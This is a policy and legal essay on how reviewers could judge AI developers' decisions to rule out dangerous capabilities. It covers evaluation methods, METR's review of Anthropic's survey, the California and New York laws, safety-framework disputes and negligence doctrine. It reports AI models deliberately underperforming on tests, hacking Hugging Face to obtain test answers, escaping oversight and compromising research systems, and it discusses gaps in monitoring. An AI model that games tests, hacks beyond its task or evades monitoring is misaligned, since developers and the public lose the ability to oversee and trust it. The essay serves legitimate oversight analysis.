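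- Failing to record the test conditions. Nobody could interpret the Zero Energy result without knowing about the router error and the missing defenders. AISI notes that evaluators don't yet publish their budgets consistently, so a reviewer can fault a developer for having no record but has less basis for faulting one that kept the record private.

### Choices on which competent evaluators differ

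- Whether to train the model further on the dangerous task. The techniques in AISI's protocol don't include it, and McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept to simple methods and called their results a lower bound. Developers that promise full elicitation might have to go further. Larkfield's decision to skip the three weeks belongs here.
- How much computing to allow. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes and looking for the budget at which that figure is lowest. This shows what a thrifty criminal might do, but a government that doesn't care about cost could spend far more. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are stable.
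- Whether one success is enough. OpenAI counts a single success in 16 for its cyber ranges but averages single attempts on CVE-Bench, because it wants to measure consistency there.
- Whether an accidental way in should count. OpenAI repaired its scenarios and tested the model again. AISI reported the Zero Energy runs as successes and disclosed the error. AISI's choice is easier to defend in a network that has no intended route, but the result then shows less about the outer defenses.
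- Whether to test the model alone or with a person. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Tests with people are closer to a threshold like Larkfield's, although they need many volunteers and results vary with their skill.
- How far to distrust a low score from a model that may recognize tests. Evaluators accept that sandbagging happens, but they have no agreed figure by which to adjust a score.
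- How much doubt should prevent a rule-out. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's three hacking benchmarks but solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a harder test that Irregular ran. OpenAI applied the High safeguards because it could not exclude the danger. Another competent evaluator could have cited the zero as grounds for a rule-out, at least until Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra the same benchmark and it succeeded 59 percent of the time.

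## Judging the reasoning when the method is unsettled

Evaluators who disagree about how to test a model may still agree that the evidence doesn't justify ruling out a particular risk. A reviewer can therefore assess whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion without relying on what other developers do. Under Bolitho, English judges similarly check whether an expert's opinion withstands logical analysis, but they start from the expert's testimony that responsible doctors would accept the treatment. A reviewer of a threshold judgment would have no such testimony and could check only the reasoning.

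### Correct, supported and careful

A rule-out is correct if the model lacks the dangerous capability. It is supported if the evidence available at the time justified the developer's confidence. The process behind it is careful if people took sensible steps to gather the evidence and look for mistakes.

Suppose Larkfield had given its model one plain instruction, watched it fail and released it. The rule-out would be unsupported, even if it was correct because the model couldn't break into a well-defended network. If Larkfield had instead built realistic networks, trained the model on hacking for three weeks and watched it fail hundreds of times, the rule-out would be well supported, but it would still be wrong if the model had been underperforming on purpose in a way nobody could detect.

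A careful process doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports the decision. One team can write a report, a second can criticize it, and a senior officer can sign it without any of them noticing that the main test was too weak to detect the danger. A careless process occasionally produces good evidence. For example, a tester might forget to stop a run and learn that the model makes no progress in a week.

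Negligence law judges conduct, so a developer can reasonably rule out a risk and turn out to be wrong. A reviewer usually can't tell at the time whether the decision is correct. They can more easily check whether the evidence supports it, because they can ask the developer to write down the argument.

### The rule-out for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds, AI R&D-4, covers a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI development until the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer work.

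Most of Anthropic's automated tests for this threshold were saturated. The system card for Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored 0.6124 on one set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have supported a rule-out. On another task, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold and at most 190 times faster with the usual one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours.

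The company therefore relied mainly on a survey asking 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6, after up to three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools, could take over an entry-level researcher's job. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the last five. Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or were more pessimistic on reflection. The system card reports the result as 0 of 16.

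Anthropic also had records of internal use in which the model had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Staff reported that the model lacked "taste" and had trouble revising its plans. Specialist teams tested the model, a separate team criticized their findings, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety framework made the decision. But Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would stop it from ruling out that the model had reached the threshold. It called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was unclear how far below the threshold the model was.

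Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also dated February, used the same survey to assess whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development in any field where very fast progress might lead to catastrophe, such as weapons or AI itself. Anthropic argued that the model was not close to automating AI research, the field the company understood best, and treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do elsewhere. It concluded that the risk was "very low". This conclusion is more confident than the system card's, but the two are consistent because automating a whole field is harder than replacing one junior researcher.

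### METR's three questions

METR examined that argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). For each major claim, it asked three questions:

- Adequacy of information: does Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or are there gaps it could easily fill?
- Analytical rigor: does the reasoning support the claim, and does Anthropic describe the strength of its evidence accurately?
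- Agreement: does METR think that evidence from the report or from anywhere else strongly supports the claim?

METR graded each problem it found by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion. A critical issue is serious enough that METR would probably reject the conclusion. The table shows METR's verdicts on four of the claims, which assume that Anthropic would make two expected corrections.

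| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
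| The same would hold if all AI developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |

METR accepted the premise in the first row and the conclusion in the third. It was unsure about the second row, which is supposed to connect them, for two reasons. First, Anthropic assumed, without arguing for it, that automation would reach AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence, such as comparisons of models with human experts in several fields. Second, a model might speed up AI research enormously without automating all of it, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out dangerously fast progress. Progress could become that fast if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, while people only chose the direction.

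### What the survey could show

METR's main complaint about the survey was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought there was a 40 percent chance would have ticked the same box as one who thought there was no chance. Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of the sixteen employees thought the model met the threshold, even if all of them had put the chance at just under 50 percent.

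A larger survey would not have fixed this, because the same range would have stayed open even if a thousand people had chosen that answer. This may be why METR rated the small sample as a minor issue and the answer options as a significant one. It suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage.

Anthropic also followed up only with the five who had given worrying answers, which could lower the number of yes answers but not raise it. Some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold. METR added that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It graded this a minor issue because it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic had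 a reason to check inconsistent answers, but it could have avoided the bias by asking everyone again.

The survey's wording leaned the same way. Its title named the safety level that would apply if the model crossed the threshold, and its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level "out or in". The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR was also skeptical that staff could judge these things accurately at all, because its randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had shown how unreliable people's impressions can be.

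The original version of the review listed another significant issue, which was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, Anthropic should have treated the answer as missing and reported that fifteen employees put the chance below 50 percent and one gave no usable answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. METR kept its other criticisms in the updated version, so it evidently didn't expect Anthropic to rebuild the argument. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version of the review because it assesses the report as Anthropic first presented it.

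### Judging the decision as of its date

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Based on the original report alone, it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. It agreed because of outside evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests of the model and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

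A reviewer judging the decision as of February can't count those months. They are good evidence that Anthropic was right, but that evidence came from releasing the model, so it can't have justified the release. Similarly, Choi's driver who runs a red light and hits no one has shown only that the road was clear. Peters worried that jurors who know about an injury will overestimate how obvious the danger was. A reviewer who knows that nothing went wrong may make the opposite mistake and be too easily satisfied.

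Evidence that Anthropic had in February but didn't publish counts toward whether the decision was reasonable, even though it can't improve the published argument. METR saw some of this evidence, including details of the model's mistakes and of how staff used the model. METR said this material meaningfully lowered its estimate of the risk, but it still needed outside evidence to call the risk very low. That suggests the rule-out was not well supported when Anthropic made it, at least not at the confidence Anthropic later expressed. This is not conclusive, because Anthropic's staff had used the model every day and may have known things that METR didn't.

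METR's severity grades are harder to use for judging the reasoning. METR grades an issue "critical" when it makes METR doubt the conclusion. Outside evidence had already convinced METR that the conclusion was true, so even a very bad argument for it might be graded only "significant". METR acknowledged that without this evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues critical if Anthropic couldn't supply it. A reviewer who wants to know whether a decision was reasonable should grade the reasoning before looking at later evidence.

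The rule-out and the release also need separate verdicts. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's framework would have required two safeguards: a certain level of security, which the company already applied to the model, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic was unsure about the threshold, so it prepared such a case anyway and published it within days of the launch. A reviewer could therefore find the rule-out poorly supported and still think the release was defensible.

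### Who controls the review

METR began its review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and shared both final versions on April 27. The pilot's terms allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and let METR publish a review that criticized it. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication has a reason to soften the draft, and readers can't tell whether that happened. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

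Outside review of these reports is still mostly optional. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company has promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, could request an outside review of it but had not.

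Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, went through part of the August report claim by claim without any special access. Some of his objections don't depend on how models should be tested. For example, Anthropic judged that it was still "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if a model had severe misalignment (roughly, unacceptable aims or reasoning) across many situations and nobody knew. Mowshowitz replied that such widespread misalignment could go unnoticed only if the company's checks had already failed, which makes those checks less likely to limit the harm. He also doubted Anthropic's assurance that monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

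Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the scarce experts needed to design and use a new chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination* reaches a split verdict much like METR's. Using only public evidence, it agrees with the conclusion but criticizes how much it depended on the opinions of a few experts, since only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also questions one automated test in which people had two to three hours and the model had a million tokens, worth about $50. It estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and asks Anthropic to show how the model's score changes with a larger budget.

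### Whether this is a measure of reasonableness

METR's review is a good counterexample to the argument that, without accepted practice, a reviewer can only approve whatever the developer decided or substitute a personal opinion. A survey that can't distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 49 percent chance can't establish that a risk is very low. People can see this, and the problem with counting a missing answer as a no, whether or not they favor further training or large token budgets. Anthropic could accept both criticisms without giving up any of its views about evaluation, and METR evidently expected it to accept at least the one about missing answers.

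The critic's best reply is that METR's strongest findings are all negative. They show where an argument fails, but they don't say how much evidence would have been enough. Suppose two reviewers each start with a 20 percent chance that Opus 4.6 could have replaced an entry-level researcher within three months. Both think that if it couldn't, a survey with no clear yes answers was 90 percent likely. They disagree about what staff would have said if it could. The first reviewer trusts the staff's judgment and thinks such a survey result would then have been only 5 percent likely. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model could do the job falls to

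(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9),

or about 1 percent. The second thinks people are poor judges of AI and puts the 5 percent figure at 25 percent, which gives a final answer of about 6 percent. Neither has made a logical mistake, and the survey can't show which of them is right. Their disagreement has moved from the conclusion to how far to trust employees.

People may also disagree about whether 6 percent is "very low". Anthropic gave no number for the phrase. METR suggested less than 1 percent as one option, which is closer to what most people would mean, but METR chose that figure itself. How low a risk needs to be also depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

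METR's first pilot review, of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, contains a partial answer. METR (2025) called the evidence "reasonably complete" because there were few places where a little more information or investigation could have significantly changed its opinion. Under this test, evidence is inadequate if the developer skipped an easy check that might have reversed the conclusion. The reviewer still has to estimate how much effort a check would have taken (rewording one survey question would have taken Anthropic almost none) and whether it could have changed anything. But those questions are narrower than whether the model is dangerous, and evaluators can often answer them from experience.

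Reviewers may also favor a company that states its premises clearly and admits its doubts over one that has better evidence but presents it badly. Developers can pass more easily by claiming less, since "we cannot rule this out" needs much less evidence than "the risk is very low". That incentive is reasonable if the weaker claim leads to stronger safeguards, but not if it changes nothing. METR and the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 both ended up agreeing with the developer, so their reviews don't show how reliably this approach would catch a developer that wrongly ruled out a risk.

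Larkfield does worse by this measure than it did by industry custom. It gave no evidence that fifteen break-ins was close to the most its model could achieve, and its security team apparently never measured how much easier the practice networks were than real ones. A reviewer could call the rule-out unsupported without knowing what any other developer does. If a few longer runs had left the score at fifteen, Larkfield would have had a real argument, and the reviewer would have had to decide whether it was strong enough to justify skipping the three weeks of training.

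## The developer's own safety framework as the measure

A reviewer can also hold a developer to what it said it would do. Larkfield promised to withhold any model that could let an unskilled person break into a well-defended company network. A reviewer who judges Larkfield by that promise doesn't need to decide how much risk the public should bear or know what other developers do, because Larkfield chose the threshold itself. For the same reason, the company would find it hard to call the measure unfair.

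### What the California and New York laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments under the framework and their results.

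The words "comply with" make a company's policy legally binding, but the company still decides most of its contents. The section doesn't specify a dangerous score, a required test, or the level of confidence needed for a rule-out. Developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors, but the section sets no minimum amount of outside assessment. They must review the framework every year and update it "as appropriate".

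The section also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". As worded, the exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework could use it against a charge of misleading the public, but not against a charge of failing to comply. The section doesn't provide a way for a judge to decide what was reasonable.

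New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's language, including the duty to comply and the good-faith exception. It requires slightly more of the framework, which must describe "in detail how" the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects. A one-sentence description of a company's approach to outside assessment might satisfy California, but New York officials could object that it isn't detailed enough.

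An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The RAISE Act does not let injured people sue under it, so a hospital would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

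Both laws address catastrophic risk, which New York defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. A break-in that shut down one hospital for a week might not meet either threshold. Both legislatures also said in their findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings create no duty, but these suggest that neither legislature thought a developer could meet its whole responsibility by following its own framework.

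### Enforcement so far

The first public incident to test SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state took the position that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said the governor had been wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill. New York's law may have a similar gap. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

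California sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two broader laws on its first page, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, but missed signs that its agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI allegedly acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

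Four campaign groups filed a wider suit the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, and California courts let plaintiffs prove one by showing that the defendant broke another statute. Either suit could therefore test SB 53's duty to comply, but no court has decided either one.

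The choice of law affects how much a losing defendant could have to pay. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged practices, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

### Internal policies in negligence cases

An injured hospital could bring up Larkfield's framework without relying on either statute. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts treat a company's internal rules as relevant to negligence but not decisive, and they cite Saunders v. Consumers Energy, a 2022 federal case against a Michigan utility.

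There is a good reason not to treat a developer's own rules as decisive. Suppose a developer requires three people to approve every release, although ordinary care requires only two. If a release with two approvals automatically counted as negligence, the developer would be worse off than a competitor that never made such a rule, and its lawyers would advise it to write fewer rules.

The rules can still hurt a company that departs from them. In Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck, a company's own documents referred to outside safety standards, which supported an inference that it considered them relevant. Larkfield's framework could be used the same way. A company that has named unskilled hackers as a danger will have trouble arguing that it couldn't have foreseen that danger.

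A plaintiff might go further and argue that the framework created a duty. Under the doctrine of voluntary undertaking, someone who takes on a protective task can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no obligation to take it on. Hurwitz and Lu note that parties made a similar argument in litigation over Syngenta's genetically modified corn, where the alleged undertaking was the company's adoption of an industry policy. The hospital would find this argument difficult to make because courts usually ask whether the defendant increased the danger or whether someone relied on the promise, and the hospital may never have heard of Larkfield.

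A published framework is also a statement to the public, and a plaintiff can try to prove it false. In Herrera v. Sherrill, a federal court in Maryland let experts testify that the defendant had promoted its product as meeting certain technical standards without testing whether it did. California is making a similar argument when it calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. The state would have to show that OpenAI misdescribed its own conduct, but not what a careful developer does.

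### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated its cybersecurity capability as High because it could not rule that level out. The company's *Preparedness Framework* links that level to safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

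OpenAI had written in the model's system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High hacking ability alone made the safeguards necessary for internal use. It said it had meant to require them when such ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release rather than at the same time.

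A reviewer could settle the clause's meaning by asking what OpenAI intended. That would give OpenAI a great deal of control, because only OpenAI has evidence of its intention, and it published this reading together with the model whose compliance depended on it. The claim would be much more credible if internal documents from before the model existed showed that staff already read the clause that way.

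Contract law offers a stricter approach. When a term has two reasonable meanings, a court may choose the one less favorable to the party that wrote it, because that party could have written it more clearly. Under this rule, OpenAI's statement that its wording was ambiguous would count against it. The Midas Project's reading would win if it was reasonable, and OpenAI conceded that the text could give that impression.

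But a safety framework isn't a contract, and even in contract cases courts tend to use this rule only after other methods of interpretation have failed. SB 53 also carries penalties, and courts often resolve doubts about a penal law in the defendant's favor, so that people have fair warning of what the law forbids. This second objection is weaker here than for an ordinary statute, because the company wrote the rule and has little need for warning about it. How a California court would rule is still uncertain.

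If OpenAI's reading was right, its compliance depended on ruling out long-range autonomy, and the evidence for doing so was thin. OpenAI had no robust test for this ability and no settled threshold, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench and on the judgment of its own experts. In the same system card, OpenAI interpreted the model's hacking results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model make progress after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens.

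None of this shows that the model could have sabotaged OpenAI's research. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use suggested the model had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring was not done in real time, and OpenAI acknowledged that it fell short of what a full report on internal safeguards would need. A reviewer who used the framework to avoid judging test results would still have to judge them, though on a narrower question.

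### The July 2026 incident and the Critical threshold

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. Two of its models had carried it out, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

Several critics said the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. A model qualifies if it can attack many well-protected systems through unknown flaws. It also qualifies, as Nolan (2026) explains in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified the safeguards and security standards for it.

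Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but he conceded that the wording left OpenAI room to disagree. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI might say that a model must also find flaws that give deep control of an operating system.

Interpreting the framework's wording against OpenAI helps less here than in February. A reviewer can choose between two meanings of an ambiguous clause, but reading "all" as "some" is a stretch. Critics would do better with the second route, as Nolan describes it, which doesn't require finding every kind of flaw. They would have to show that the target was well defended and the strategy was new, and the framework's readers could disagree about both.

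OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, but it promised a technical report. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged in an August 26 report that the models had also compromised parts of its research infrastructure. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. A reviewer could reasonably welcome the disclosure and these changes and still not know whether OpenAI had kept its pledge to halt.

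OpenAI handled its next model, Astra, differently, slowing it in August and rating it Critical on September 1. This makes it harder to argue that the threshold's wording was too unclear to act on, since OpenAI acted on it within weeks, even though doing so put it at some disadvantage. It doesn't settle whether the July models had already crossed the threshold.

After the July incident, OpenAI's February explanation also limited how the company could defend itself. It had said that its misalignment safeguards became necessary when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. Models that reportedly worked on their own for days seemed to meet that condition, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were. A developer that interprets its framework narrowly to escape one charge can be held to that interpretation in the next case, so the framework may become a more precise measure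 with use.

It is much easier to check whether a promised document is missing. In September, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A reviewer could look for the promise and then the assessment without judging how capable Astra was.

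### Kept promises and poor promises

A developer can keep its promise and still act carelessly, because the promise may be too weak. xAI's framework of August 2025 had an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and xAI said the rule didn't apply to coding models. xAI later released a second model that scored 49 percent.

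A reviewer can easily fault the first release, at least if the framework has no exception for coding models. The second release complied, so a reviewer who applied only the framework would have to pass it, even though lying 49 percent of the time instead of 51 does not make a model safe.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, defends laws that let companies decide what their safety frameworks contain, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators probably shouldn't write the standards, but objects to letting the regulated companies do it. Ball's argument is a good reason for SB 53 not to name a test or a score, but it gives a reviewer no reason to treat a company's chosen score as adequate. Tort law avoids this difficulty by treating the framework as evidence, so even if the company kept its promise, a plaintiff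 can argue that a careful company would have promised more.

Vague promises are harder to judge a company by, since it can hardly break them. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6 percent on a hard reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for the base model. Asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the evaluations of that model applied. It later said it had done additional ones. A week afterwards it released a newer model, which Gallagher took as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. The word "material" is open to interpretation, but a gain of that size seems material on almost any reading, so even a vague promise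 can rule out some conduct.

Companies can also divide their promises between two documents. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy it, separate from its more detailed *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards tied to them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is also separate from its *Preparedness Framework*. This may be why Nolan called the *Preparedness Framework* voluntary in July, after describing its commitments as legally binding in February. A court enforcing SB 53 might look only at the compliance document, but an auditor or a jury can read both, and might ask why a company that thought a safeguard necessary in one left it out of the other.

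Larkfield has one document, and the important word in it is "could". The company might say a model "could" let an unskilled person break in only if tests show it doing so. The hospital would say the word covers any model for which Larkfield can't rule this out. If a reviewer reads the clause against Larkfield because Larkfield wrote it, the company would find it very hard to argue that it had ruled out the danger after fifteen break-ins out of forty. It would have to prove that its practice networks were much easier than real ones, a difference it never measured. But Larkfield didn't promise in the framework to train the model further before ruling a danger out, so the reviewer couldn't use the framework to fault it for skipping the three weeks of further training.

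### The cost of a strict promise

A strict framework gives a developer a reason to conclude that its models are safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because a model over certain thresholds would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. As an insider he is well placed to know, though he is also defending colleagues.

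The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose partly because OpenAI was cautious. It admitted that it could not rule out the High level, and critics then asked for the safeguards that level required. If OpenAI had ruled it out, citing the model's failures in Irregular's hardest scenarios, critics would have had to challenge that decision before accusing the company of omitting High-level safeguards. A reviewer who accepts the developer's rating and checks only whether safeguards followed from it rewards developers that rate their models too low. Reviewers can avoid this by examining the evidence for ruling out a level at least as closely as they examine compliance after a threshold is crossed.

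The reviewer can also treat some breaches as more serious than others. A company that misses a deadline in an unusually demanding policy has not necessarily been careless, and may still be doing more than its competitors. A company needs a much stronger justification for skipping a safeguard it had described as necessary to prevent a severe harm.

### Changing the text

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

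SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework, but the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. This provision doesn't clearly forbid a company from changing a rule, releasing a model under the new rule a week later and publishing the justification after that. It also doesn't require the justification to be a good one. If Anthropic's compliance document is its framework for legal purposes, a change to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* may not trigger the publication requirement.

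Reviewers can limit this problem by applying the version of the framework in force when the developer made its decision. OpenAI could not excuse the February release by rewriting its framework in August, even if the new wording reflects what the company meant all along. If a company weakens a rule shortly before a release that would have broken it, the reviewer can treat the revision as part of the release decision and ask for the reasons for both.

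Those reasons may have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Kaplan's reason was competition. If less careful companies would build the same models anyway, Anthropic might lose a great deal by pausing and protect the public very little. That could be a sensible argument for changing the rule, but it isn't evidence that the models had become safer. To assess the argument, a reviewer would have to estimate how much harm a pause would prevent and how much Anthropic would lose, and neither version of the framework includes those estimates.

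## Weighing risk against the cost of precaution directly

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided The T.J. Hooper, wrote a formula for comparing the harm a precaution would prevent with the burden of taking it. A reviewer can use it without knowing what other developers do or what the developer under review promised.

### The Hand formula

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) concerned a barge, the Anna C, that sank off Manhattan in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug had checked its mooring lines carelessly while moving another barge, and six barges drifted away. The Anna C struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, employed to look after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before and had no good excuse for still being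 away 21 hours later. The companies behind the tug argued that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

Hand reviewed the earlier cases and found no general rule about when a bargee's absence is the owner's fault. He thought there could be none, because the danger changes with the weather and the crowding of the harbor. The owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if

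B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, because workers were constantly moving barges in the wartime harbor and might make mistakes in their hurry. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether a bargee also had to stay aboard at night and said that custom might settle that question, so he did not intend the formula to replace custom everywhere.

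### One precaution at a time

As Hand wrote it, the formula compares the burden of a precaution with the whole expected loss, but most precautions remove only part of a risk. Hand thought the bargee could not have kept the barges from breaking loose, because the tug's men would have ignored him. The bargee could only have called for help before the Anna C sank.

The marginal version of the formula allows for this. If P₀ is the probability of the loss without the precaution and P₁ is the probability with it, omitting the precaution is negligent if

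B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

Suppose an unattended barge worth $50,000 has a 1 in 5,000 chance of sinking each day, which is an expected loss of $10 a day. Hiring a bargee costs $8 a day and reduces the expected loss to $4. Under Hand's original wording, the owner must hire him because $8 is less than $10. But the bargee prevents only $6 of loss a day, so the marginal version doesn't require the owner to hire him.

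A reviewer can weigh risk against cost again for each further precaution, such as another day of testing. AISI found that each doubling of the computing budget adds roughly the same amount to a model's success rate, so each extra day of testing raises that rate by less than the day before. At some point another day costs more than it is worth, even for a very dangerous model.

### *Helling v. Carey*

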